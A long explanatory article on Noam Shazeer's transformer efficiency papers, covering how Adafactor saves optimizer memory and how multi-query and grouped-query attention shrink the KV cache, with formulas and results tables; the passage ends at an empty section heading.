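# Noam Shazeer's efficiency papers: Adafactor, multi-query attention, GLU variants and talking-heads attention

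## Background: the four papers and the costs of a transformer

Between 2018 and 2020 Noam Shazeer, then a researcher at Google, wrote or co-wrote four short papers on the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. Each proposes one small change. One cuts the memory used in training, another makes a trained model produce text faster, and two improve a model's quality while barely changing its size.

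Shazeer joined Google in 2000. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), where a footnote credits Shazeer with proposing its central mechanism, multi-head attention. He left Google in 2021, after the company chose not to push ahead with a chatbot he had championed, and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google brought him back in August 2024, and he became co-lead of Gemini, its main family of AI models. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. He leads research on AI architecture there, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026), which cites the data company Dealroom.

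The four papers came out over 23 months:

- April 2018: Shazeer and Stern (2018), in *Adafactor*, showed that a training algorithm can keep row and column totals instead of a separate statistic for every parameter, and still train a translation model about as well.
- November 2019: Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, proposed multi-query attention, in which parallel attention computations share one set of stored vectors, and reported much faster text generation for a small loss of quality.
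- February 2020: Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put a gate (a multiplication of two signals) into the feed-forward layers and got better predictions from a model of the same size.
- March 2020: Shazeer, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *Talking-Heads Attention*, added small learned matrices that mix information between the parallel attention computations, again with better predictions. The five authors were Shazeer, Zhenzhong Lan, Youlong Cheng, Nan Ding and Le Hou.

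### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The computation depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, most of which are in large matrices. At each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and the software measures their error against the actual tokens. The software then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with each parameter. An algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The smaller of the two main transformer models of 2017 took 100,000 of these steps in 12 hours on eight graphics chips.

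Inside the model each token becomes a vector, 512 numbers long in that same model. The vectors pass through a stack in which two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Feed-forward layers process each position's vector separately: one matrix widens it from 512 numbers to 2,048, a function called ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and a second matrix brings the result back to 512. As a formula, with bias vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$:

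$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

Vaswani and colleagues built their model for translation, so it had two stacks of layers: an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that generates the translation. Most current language models keep only the decoder.

An attention layer derives three shorter vectors from each token's vector by multiplying it with three learned matrices. They are the query, the key and the value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may draw on, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, and turns them into weights with the softmax function. The output is the average of the values under those weights. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

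$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attention divides the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ before the softmax because long vectors produce large dot products. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push softmax into a region where the gradients are tiny and learning stalls.

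One set of weights gives only one average per token, so multi-head attention runs several of these computations in parallel. Each computation, called a head, has its own matrices for queries, keys and values, and a final matrix combines the outputs. The 2017 model had eight heads with vectors of 64 numbers, so the total computation stayed close to that of a single head with vectors of 512. The drawback is that, at a fixed size, adding heads shortens the queries and keys. In each encoder layer, the attention matrices hold about 1.05 million parameters and the feed-forward matrices about 2.1 million.

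### Training and generation

During training the full correct text is available, so the model can predict the tokens at all positions in parallel. A mask stops it from using the answers by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

During generation, the model has to run once for each new token, because each token depends on the ones before it. Each run needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, which implementations store in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and the chip reads all of it at every step.

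In the multi-query paper, Shazeer timed training and generation for an ordinary multi-head translation model on a TPU, Google's AI chip. Training took 13.2 microseconds for each pair of one input and one target token. Generation took 46 microseconds per output token in the decoder alone, about three and a half times as long. Training involves more arithmetic per token because it also has to compute gradients, so something other than arithmetic was slowing generation down.

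### What a transformer costs

Arithmetic is still the most familiar cost. In *Hot Chips Keynote*, an address to chip designers, Shazeer (2025) recalled an estimate he had used in 2018 that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with a billion parameters on a billion tokens in one day then takes roughly $10^{14}$ operations per second, which a single rented TPU of the time could supply. Training a model with a hundred billion parameters on a hundred billion tokens in a week takes about $10^{17}$ operations per second, which requires a supercomputer. Since a larger model also needs more text to make use of its size, he described training computation as quadratic in the number of parameters.

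Memory capacity is the amount of data a chip can hold. Shazeer and Stern argued that by 2018 computing power had grown so much faster than memory capacity that memory had become an important limit on the size of models. Adam, the optimizer Vaswani and colleagues used, increases the memory needed because it keeps two extra numbers for every parameter: a running average of its gradients and a running average of their squares, known as the second moment. These numbers are the optimizer state. For a billion parameters at four bytes each, Adam raises the requirement from 4 gigabytes to 12, not counting gradients or intermediate results. Adafactor was designed to avoid most of this increase.

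Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. According to Shazeer, arithmetic capacity on 2019 hardware could exceed memory bandwidth by two orders of magnitude, so a chip stays busy only if it performs many operations on each number it loads. This is easy during training, because the chip uses each loaded matrix for thousands of token positions. During generation, the chip performs few operations per number loaded, because it loads all the parameters and the entire KV cache to produce a single token. Serving many users at once lets the chip use the same loaded parameters for all of them, but it must still load a separate cache for each user's text. Multi-query attention reduces the amount of data to load by making the cache smaller.

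Parameter count is mainly the source of the other three costs, because each added parameter takes up memory, has to be moved to the arithmetic units and adds operations. The goal of the two 2020 papers is to get better results from a given number of parameters. *GLU Variants* modifies the plain feed-forward layer, which has a single simple nonlinearity. *Talking-Heads Attention* addresses the trade-off between the number of heads and their width. Shazeer and colleagues believed that very short queries and keys carry too little information for their dot product to work as a test of relevance, and they looked for a way to have many heads without that problem.

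Shazeer's August 2025 keynote covers much of the same ground as the papers. Under the heading "What LLMs Want from Hardware", he listed what large language models need: raw computing speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and bandwidth in the network between chips. He suggested, with a question mark on the slide, that the gains from each are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling brings about the same improvement. He added that low numerical precision is often acceptable and that determinism, getting identical results from identical runs, is "REALLY nice to have". Adafactor saves memory capacity, and multi-query attention saves memory bandwidth. None of the four papers deals with the network, which Shazeer addressed separately in his work on Mesh-TensorFlow, a system for splitting one model across many processors.

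Another list in the same slides covers what improves the models, including more parameters, more depth, more training examples, better "information flow" and, with another question mark, "nonlinearities". Gated feed-forward layers and talking heads would fit under the last two, though Shazeer did not say so explicitly. Multi-query attention is the only one of the four ideas he named when he summed up his work since 2018.

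### Measuring quality at equal size

The papers judge quality mainly by two numbers. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

$$\ln(\mathrm{PPL}) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid \text{context})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text and $x_t$ is the correct token at position $t$. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. The baseline model in *Talking-Heads Attention* scored 1.678. Raising $e$ to that power gives a perplexity of about 5.4, equivalent to guessing among 5.4 equally likely tokens. Scores are comparable only between models that do the same task and split text into tokens the same way. In the multi-query paper, the baseline translation model has a log-perplexity of 1.424 per piece of a word, while the baseline language model has a perplexity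 of 29.9 per whole word, or a log-perplexity of about 3.4. The higher score doesn't mean the language model is worse, because it had longer units to predict and no source sentence to use.

BLEU measures the quality of a machine translation by comparing it with a human reference translation. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it calculates what share of those in the machine's output also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the output is too short. Scores range from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The larger transformer of 2017 scored 28.4 from English to German, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems. Shazeer's baseline model of 2019 scored 27.7 when it chose the most probable token at each step, and 28.4 when the software kept four candidate translations as it went (a method called beam search). Since the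 decoding method alone changed the score by 0.7, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two designs is weak evidence that one is better.

Either score tends to improve when a model gets bigger, so a fair comparison holds the parameter count fixed. Shazeer and colleagues doubled the number of heads in the baseline from 12 to 24 without making the heads narrower, which doubled both the parameters and the arithmetic in the attention layers. Log-perplexity fell from 1.678 to 1.625. A new design that added as many parameters could show the same gain even if the design itself didn't help.

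The papers therefore offset changes in parameter count elsewhere in the model. Sharing keys and values removes parameters, so Shazeer widened the feed-forward layers until the translation model was back at 211 million parameters. Gating adds a third matrix to each feed-forward layer, so he made the hidden layer a third narrower. Models of equal size can still differ in speed. Talking-heads attention adds very few parameters but a fair number of multiplications, so the quality scores have to be read alongside the time per training step.

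It is harder to measure how widely other developers adopted these ideas than how well they worked in Shazeer's experiments. The evidence comes mostly from published reports and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The leading closed laboratories disclose little about their architectures, and in June 2026 The Information reported that frontier AI companies were moving to publish less of their research. Shazeer was co-leading Gemini when he gave the 2025 keynote, and he did not describe in his slides how Gemini is built. Closed models may therefore use methods that are missing from the public record.

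## Adafactor: training with less optimizer memory

### What Adam stores

Adam gives every parameter its own step size. At step $t$ it takes the parameter's gradient $g_t$ and updates two running averages:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The average $m_t$, called the first moment or momentum, smooths out the noise between batches. The average $v_t$ is the second moment. Adam then moves the parameter by

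$$-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero. Because of the division, a parameter with gradients around 0.001 moves about as far as one with gradients around 10. The usual settings, according to Altinel (2025), in *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers*, are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so $m_t$ covers roughly the last 10 steps and $v_t$ the last 1,000.

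A feed-forward layer in a large model might have a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix, which contains 67 million parameters. Adam stores 134 million numbers for this matrix, or 537 MB at four bytes each. Adafactor stores one number per row and one per column, for a total of 20,480 numbers, or 82 KB.

### The estimate from row and column sums

Let $V$ be the matrix of averaged squared gradients that Adam would store for one weight matrix. Shazeer and Stern keep only its row sums $R$ and column sums $C$, and estimate each entry as

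$$\hat V_{ij} = \frac{R_i\,C_j}{\sum_{k,l} V_{kl}}$$

Statisticians use the same formula to compute the expected counts in a table when rows and columns are independent. The estimate has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one another. It is exact if $V$ also has rank 1.

Other rank-1 estimates are possible, so Shazeer and Stern chose a measure of error and looked for the estimate that minimizes it. Their measure is the generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a true value $p$ and an estimate $q$ is

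$$d(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} - p + q$$

The divergence is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. We write the estimate as $a_i b_j$, sum the divergence over all entries and set the derivative with respect to $a_i$ to zero. This gives $a_i \sum_j b_j = \sum_j V_{ij}$, so each row of the best estimate has the same sum as the corresponding row of $V$. The derivative with respect to $b_j$ gives the same condition for the columns. The formula above gives the only rank-1 matrix that meets both conditions.

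Adafactor can update its row and column sums from each step's squared gradients without storing the full $V$, because the row sums of an average equal the average of the row sums, and the same is true of columns. The more familiar singular value decomposition gives the rank-1 matrix with the smallest squared error, but singular vectors can't be averaged this way, so an exact decomposition would require storing the full matrix. Approximations built from several singular vectors can also contain negative entries, which have no real square root to divide by.

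The best rank-1 estimate can still be far off for a single parameter. For example:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat V = \begin{pmatrix} 8.33 & 1.67\\ 1.67 & 0.33\end{pmatrix}$$

The row sums are 10 and 2, the column sums are also 10 and 2, and the total is 12. Adafactor therefore estimates the last entry as $2 \times 2 / 12 \approx 0.33$, while the true value is 1. Since the optimizer divides by the square root of the estimate, that parameter's update is about 1.7 times as large as it should be. The two parameters with an estimate of 1.67 get updates about 23% too small. *CAME* (2023) proposes a correction for such errors and shows a one-layer network that follows a different training path under Adafactor than under Adam.

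In Shazeer and Stern's translation experiments, replacing the full second moment with the factored one did little harm, lowering the BLEU score from 25.6 to 25.4. Using only row averages gave 25.2, but using only column averages produced a useless model that scored 0.3. The likely reason is the embedding matrix, which has one row per token. Common tokens get much larger gradients than rare ones, and column averages erase that difference.

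### Training without momentum

Factoring removes one of Adam's two numbers per parameter. Shazeer and Stern removed the other by setting $\beta_1$ to zero, so each update uses only the current gradient. This worked as long as training began with a warm-up, in which the step size rose gradually over the first 10,000 steps. Without a warm-up, BLEU fell to 0.1.

They traced the failure to an out-of-date second moment. Early in training the model changes quickly, and an average over 1,000 steps lags behind. If a parameter's gradients suddenly grow, $\hat v_t$ is still small and the update is far too large. To detect this, they computed the root mean square (RMS) of a whole matrix's updates, $u = g/\sqrt{\hat v}$, before multiplying by the step size. The RMS should be close to 1 if the second moment is accurate. It stayed close to 1 with $\beta_2 = 0.9$ but swung well above and below 1 with $\beta_2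 = 0.999$. The swings also appeared in runs that trained stably with a warm-up, so instability could not have caused them.

Simply shortening the average was no solution, since $\beta_2 = 0.9$ gave only 18.4 BLEU with a warm-up and 15.6 without. Adafactor instead uses update clipping. Whenever the RMS of a matrix's updates exceeds 1, it divides them all by that RMS:

$$\hat U = \frac{U}{\max(1,\ \mathrm{RMS}(U))}$$

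Gradient clipping, which is more common, limits the gradient before the division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, so an outdated $\hat v$ can still make the update too large. Without a warm-up, update clipping raised the factored version from 0.2 to 22.4 BLEU. The threshold matters, since a limit of 2 left the score at 0.2 in a test on the unfactored version.

Adafactor also replaces the constant $\beta_2$ with a schedule, $1 - t^{-0.8}$, which is 0 at the first step, 0.975 at step 100 and 0.9994 at step 10,000. The average of squared gradients therefore covers few steps early on, while the model is changing fast, and many steps later. The average needs no correction for starting at zero, because the first step overwrites the starting value. Without a warm-up, training with this schedule alone was still unstable and scored 0.1 BLEU. Combining the schedule with clipping, but not factoring, raised the score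 to 22.4.

The last change is to the step size. In Adam, $\alpha$ sets roughly how far a parameter moves, regardless of the parameter's size. Adafactor multiplies a relative step size by the RMS of the matrix's parameters, with a floor of 0.001 so that parameters starting at zero can move. The recommended relative step is the smaller of 0.01 and $1/\sqrt{t}$, so for the first 10,000 steps an update changes a matrix by up to about 1% of its size. Shazeer and Stern credit Geoffrey Hinton with the observation that training works well when updates are a hundredth to a thousandth of the size of the parameters. They tested the idea with three schemes for initializing and scaling the token embeddings. Adam's scores ranged from 24.2 to 26.4, and Adafactor's from 25.4 to 26.6.

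### The translation results

All the experiments trained a transformer on the WMT 2014 English-German data. Most runs took 100,000 steps with batches about one-eighth the size of those in the 2017 paper, which kept each run under two hours on one TPU. The BLEU scores come from a development set and are not comparable with that paper's scores.

| Optimizer | Stored for each matrix | BLEU with warm-up | BLEU without warm-up |
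|---|---|---|---|
| Adam with momentum | two numbers per parameter | 25.4 | 23.1 |
| Adam without momentum | one number per parameter | 25.6 | 0.1 |
| Factored, no momentum, update clipping | row and column sums | 25.6 | 22.4 |
| Full Adafactor | row and column sums | 25.0 | 25.5 |

The third row supports the main claim because it roughly matches Adam in both columns with almost no stored state. Full Adafactor adds the decay schedule and the relative step size. It had the best score without a warm-up and a slightly worse score than the others with one. Shazeer and Stern could not tell whether relative steps improve stability, because the relative and absolute step sizes they used were not directly comparable. Plain gradient descent, which stores nothing, reached 24.3 at best and diverged at that step size without a warm-up. The table gives one score per setting for one fairly small model,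 so it does not show how Adafactor would behave with billions of parameters, where saving memory matters most.

### Larger models brought momentum back

Adafactor's early success was in training T5, Google's 2019 family of text-to-text models with up to 11 billion parameters. Shazeer used the same training setup to test the ideas in his two 2020 papers, on GLU variants and talking-heads attention.

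DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, had less success with Adafactor. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, Adafactor worked well at 1.4 billion parameters, but at 7.1 billion it was less stable than Adam and gave worse results. The team trained Gopher with Adam and used Adafactor only for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, where it reduced the hardware needed. DeepMind trained its next model, Chinchilla, with AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate term that shrinks the weights slightly at every step (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022).

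In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google used a modified Adafactor to train an image model with nearly two billion parameters. The parameters took up 8 GiB, and Adam would have added 16 GiB. Adafactor "did not work out of the box", so they kept its factoring but restored momentum at two bytes per number, switched off the relative step size and capped $\beta_2$ at 0.999. This version added 4 GiB, compared with almost nothing for the original design, and performed as well as Adam or slightly better.

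The developers of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model of 2022, departed further from the original Adafactor by using momentum and turning off the factoring. They kept the relative step size and the decay schedule, neither of which saves memory. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) describes PaLM's optimizer as a hybrid of Adafactor and AdamW, and notes that researchers had moved away from the original Adafactor for large-scale training. It suggests the reason may be the factored second moment or the missing momentum, but doesn't separate their effects.

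The same paper gives good evidence for update clipping. In training runs of image-and-text models with AdamW, 28 of 30 sudden jumps in the error came one to eight steps after a jump in the RMS that Shazeer and Stern had monitored. A match this close would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Adding update clipping to AdamW removed the jumps and gave better accuracy than gradient clipping. The instability occurred despite a long warm-up, so the problem was more general than it had seemed from the 2018 experiments.

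### Comparisons since 2024

Several recent studies have tested Adafactor against newer optimizers. In one, *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models*, Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters and tuned the step size for each optimizer. Adafactor with momentum matched Adam at every size and was about as tolerant of a badly chosen step size, which is strong evidence that the factoring itself does little harm to performance at this scale.

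*Adam-mini* (2024), which introduces a competing memory-saving optimizer, reports that Adafactor was slower and gave worse results than Adam-mini, both in its original form and in the vision researchers' version with momentum. The version with momentum also became unstable on a one-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. These results may differ from those of Zhao and colleagues because their main models included two stabilizing features, and they tested models without those features only up to 300 million parameters.

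The broadest comparison is by Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *OmniOpt*, who ran 24 optimizers on the same tasks. These are some results for a one-billion-parameter model trained on short texts of 256 tokens:

| Optimizer | Optimizer state (GB) | Perplexity | Optimizer time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 4.989 | 14.48 | 19 |
| 8-bit Adam | 2.534 | 14.53 | 42 |
| Adafactor | 0.004 | 14.92 | 56 |
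| Muon | 2.495 | 13.72 | 379 |
| APOLLO | 0.790 | 13.53 | 29 |

Adafactor needs about a thousandth of AdamW's memory, but its perplexity is 3% higher. The gap seems to depend on model size. Adafactor was slightly better than AdamW at 60 and 130 million parameters and slightly worse at 350 million, which fits DeepMind's experience, though the differences at the smaller sizes are tiny. The alternatives have also improved. 8-bit Adam stores Adam's averages at lower precision, which halves the memory with almost no loss in performance. APOLLO, which keeps its statistics for a compressed projection of the gradients, had the best perplexity of all.

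However, tests on short texts may overstate how well such methods work. When Li and colleagues moved to texts of 32,000 tokens, the perplexity of a one-billion-parameter model was 25.3 with APOLLO and 18.9 with AdamW. They did not include Adafactor in that test. Low-precision training is another weakness. In *ResQAdam* (2026), Adafactor fell far behind when models were trained from scratch with heavily rounded weights.

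*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, treats Adafactor mainly as a baseline that newer memory-saving methods should beat. *AdamPM* (2026) says Adafactor has been tested less extensively than Adam for training language models with billions of parameters from scratch.

### Many chips, and the rise of Muon

Large training runs can also reduce the optimizer memory on each chip by sharding, which splits the optimizer state across chips so that each one stores the state for only a slice of the parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, Adam's two averages take up 800 GB at four bytes per number. Split across 1,000 chips with 80 GB of memory each, they take up 0.8 GB per chip, so Adafactor could save at most 1% of each chip's memory. In training on a single chip, which has to hold all of the optimizer state, the saving could determine whether the model fits.

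Adam is also easier to shard across chips. It treats each parameter independently, so a chip can update its slice without data from other chips. Adafactor needs sums over whole rows and columns, which may be spread across several chips. Its stored vectors also have different shapes from the weight matrices, which caused shape mismatches when Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) combined factoring with sharded training in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*. Otherwise, in their models of up to 4 billion parameters, Adafactor behaved much like Adam with relative step sizes.

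Awkward sharding alone would probably not have ruled out Adafactor, because developers have accepted it in Muon, a 2024 optimizer. Muon keeps only momentum, which is half of Adam's state. At each step it adjusts the momentum of a whole weight matrix so that all its singular values are close to 1, which keeps a few directions from dominating the update. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) notes that this requires complete matrices, which makes sharding harder, and that Adam-style optimizers are still the most common for training language models.

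The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) nevertheless used Muon to train most of DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. It cites faster convergence and better stability, and it built a special sharding scheme to make Muon efficient. It still used AdamW for the embeddings, the final prediction layer and a few small components. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls AdamW the standard choice, but reports that the Kimi K2 models, another leading Chinese open-weight line, also used Muon.

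The size of Muon's advantage over AdamW is disputed. Some developers have reported that Muon is twice as efficient. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) puts the advantage at only 1.1 to 1.2 times for the same number of tokens, and argues that some earlier comparisons used too low a step size for AdamW. In the small-scale tests of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison on equal data, but AdamW did better on language models when training time was equal. In a run on thousands of chips, even a modest gain in learning speed matters a lot, whereas Adafactor's saving is small.

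### Where factoring still helps

Adafactor remains useful to people with few chips. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, compared optimizers at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, with separate tuning for each. On a model with 30 million parameters, Adam, Adafactor, Muon and even plain gradient descent reached similar results with small batches, and the gaps widened as batches grew. They argue that large batches mean fewer and larger steps, which can overshoot, and that momentum dampens the resulting oscillations. Small steps overshoot little, so leaving out momentum does less harm.

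They then fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. Adam's state for a model this size takes 32 GB at four bytes per number. People who lack the memory often use LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. Marek and colleagues found that Adafactor with a small batch could train all the parameters in about as much memory as LoRA, and that it gave the best trade-off between memory and performance. *AdaLomo* (2023) also found that Adafactor performed about as well as AdamW when continuing the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Chinese text and Python code.

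Factoring also plays a role in more elaborate optimizers. Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, tracks how the gradients in a matrix's rows and columns vary together. *SOAP* (2024) proves that an idealized Shampoo is equivalent to an idealized Adafactor run in rotated coordinates, with axes derived from those records. The SOAP optimizer runs Adam in these coordinates, and the paper reports that Adam does only very slightly better than Adafactor there. The rank-1 estimate thus seems to lose little once the axes are well chosen. SOAP's weakness is its memory use. Its state was about 4.5 times the size of AdamW's in the tests of *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026). The factored variant in that paper halves SOAP's state with almost no loss of quality, but its state is still more than twice the size of AdamW's.

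## Multi-query attention: faster text generation

### Why generation is slow

A chip that generates text does very little arithmetic with each number it loads. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) gives figures for Nvidia's H100. With multi-head attention, the chip uses each number in the KV cache for one multiplication and one addition. At two bytes per number, that is one operation per byte. The H100 could perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to load a byte, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. The imbalance is growing, because every two years arithmetic speed has roughly tripled while memory bandwidth has risen by a factor of 1.6.

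Shazeer expressed the problem as a ratio of memory accesses to arithmetic operations, which should be as low as possible. Let $n$ be the number of tokens in a text, $d$ the length of a token's vector, $h$ the number of heads and $b$ the number of texts the chip processes at once. Each head's keys and values have length $k = d/h$, and the analysis assumes that $n$ is at most $d$. Leaving out constant factors, an attention layer needs $bnd^2$ operations to generate $n$ tokens for each of the $b$ texts, mostly to multiply vectors by the learned matrices. The memory accesses have two parts:

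- The cache accounts for $bn^2d$, because at each of $n$ steps the chip reads up to $n$ keys and values for every text.
- The learned matrices account for $nd^2$, because the chip loads them once per step for all the texts together.

Dividing by the number of operations gives

$$\frac{bn^2d + nd^2}{bnd^2} = \frac{n}{d} + \frac{1}{b}$$

A larger batch shrinks $1/b$ but does not change $n/d$. When $n$ is close to $d$, the chip makes about one memory access per operation. In training, the ratio of memory accesses to operations is only $1/k + 1/(bn)$, or about 0.008 for Shazeer's translation model.

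### One set of keys and values for all heads

One way to reduce $n/d$ is to attend to fewer tokens, for example only the most recent ones. Shazeer instead made the stored data for each token smaller. In multi-query attention every head keeps its own query matrix $W^Q_i$, but the layer has only one key matrix $W^K$ and one value matrix $W^V$. For a token with vector $x$ and the earlier tokens' vectors stacked in $X$, head $i$ computes

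$$\mathrm{head}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(xW^Q_i)(XW^K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{k}}\right)XW^V$$

Multi-head attention would have $W^K_i$ and $W^V_i$ in this formula. The heads can still focus on different tokens because their queries differ, but they all search the same keys and average the same values. The amount of arithmetic stays about the same, while the cache shrinks by a factor of $h$. The ratio becomes

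$$\frac{1}{d} + \frac{n}{dh} + \frac{1}{b}$$

The new term $1/d$ comes from reading and writing the layer's inputs, queries and outputs, which was negligible next to the larger cache.

Many current texts are much longer than $d$ tokens, so the assumption behind these formulas fails. Attention then accounts for most of the arithmetic, and the ratio of memory access to arithmetic levels off near 1 for multi-head attention and near $1/h$ for multi-query attention. Zadouri and colleagues similarly estimate one operation per byte for multi-head attention and about $h$ for multi-query attention. Even with 64 heads, the H100 would still have unused arithmetic capacity.

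The size of the cache for one text is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens}$$

where the 2 stands for keys and values. Consider a model with 80 layers and 64 query heads of size 128, which stores numbers in two bytes and has a text of 131,072 tokens in its cache. The table includes grouped-query attention (GQA), a later compromise in which each group of query heads shares one set of keys and values. The last column assumes the H100's bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second.

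| Design | Key-value heads per layer | Cache | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 64 | 344 GB | 103 ms |
| GQA with 8 groups | 8 | 43 GB | 13 ms |
| Multi-query | 1 | 5.4 GB | 1.6 ms |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the multi-head cache for this one text would fill more than four H100s, not counting the model's parameters.

### The 2019 experiments

Shazeer tested the idea on a translation model with six layers in each stack and eight heads of size 128. He replaced every attention layer with the multi-query version and widened the feed-forward layers from 4,096 to 5,440 to keep the total at 211 million parameters. He also trained a language model with 192 million parameters on the Billion-Word Benchmark.

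Multi-head attention with fewer or smaller heads also has a smaller cache, so he trained four such models for comparison. Each stores 128 numbers for keys and 128 for values per token and layer, as many as the multi-query model.

| Attention | Heads × size | Translation: BLEU | Translation: log-perplexity | Language model: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 8 × 128 | 26.7 | 1.424 | 29.9 |
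| Multi-query | 8 × 128 | 26.5 | 1.439 | 30.2 |
| Multi-head | 1 × 128 | 25.8 | 1.518 | 31.2 |
| Multi-head | 2 × 64 | 26.2 | 1.480 | 31.1 |
| Multi-head | 4 × 32 | 26.1 | 1.488 | 31.0 |
| Multi-head | 8 × 16 | 25.8 | 1.513 | 30.9 |

The BLEU scores are from the development set. Multi-query attention was slightly worse than the baseline on all three measures, and clearly better than every other design with the same cache size. On the test set with beam search, it scored 28.5 BLEU and the baseline scored 28.4, so the loss was too small to show up reliably in translations. Keeping many full-size queries evidently matters more than giving each head its own keys and values.

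The speed gain was much larger. Shazeer generated 1,024 translations at once on a TPU, with 128 tokens in each source and target text. Multi-query attention cut the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a factor of 12, and from 203 to 32 microseconds with beam search. Training time hardly changed, as expected from the analysis. Limiting the decoder's self-attention to the latest 32 tokens cut the multi-head time to 23 microseconds, and combining this limit with multi-query attention cut it to 3.3.

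The factor of 12 is larger than the formulas suggest. With $n = 128$, $d = 1{,}024$, $h = 8$ and 128 texts per TPU core, the ratio falls from about 0.13 to 0.024, a factor of about five. The formulas omit constant factors, and Shazeer did not explain the rest of the gain.

### Lost quality and grouped-query attention

Larger models had more trouble with multi-query attention. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) trained several T5-Large models with it from scratch. The error jumped frequently during training, and the finished models diverged immediately when fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs. Ainslie and colleagues also pointed out that larger models usually have more heads, so sharing a single set of keys and values is a more drastic cut for them.

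The number of groups in GQA determines the size of the cut. GQA with one group is multi-query attention, and with as many groups as heads it is multi-head attention.

Developers can also convert an existing multi-head model instead of training a new one. For each group, they average the heads' key matrices into one matrix and do the same with the value matrices. They then continue the original training for another 5% of its steps so that the model adapts. For T5-XXL, the largest T5 model, this took about 600 chip-days on TPUs. Averaging worked better than keeping one head's matrices. With GQA, the converted model performed reasonably even before the extra training, while the multi-query version needed that training to be useful. Extending the extra training to 10% of the original steps helped only a little more.

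Ainslie and colleagues compared the converted models on five summarization datasets, one translation task and one question-answering task:

| Model | Average score | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, multi-head | 46.0 | 0.37 |
| T5-XXL, multi-head | 47.2 | 1.51 |
| T5-XXL, multi-query | 46.6 | 0.24 |
| T5-XXL, GQA with 8 groups | 47.1 | 0.28 |

GQA kept nearly all of the quality and was more than five times as fast as multi-head attention. The results in the table also support multi-query attention, since the large multi-query model was both faster and better than the smaller multi-head one. A developer with a fixed budget for generation could therefore accept the loss in quality from multi-query attention and use a bigger model.

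Most of the average comes from summarization scores based on word overlap, a measure Ainslie and colleagues call flawed. They did not train a large GQA model from scratch for comparison, and they tested only encoder-decoder models. They expected GQA to have a greater advantage over multi-query attention in decoder-only models, which are now standard.

### Splitting the cache across chips

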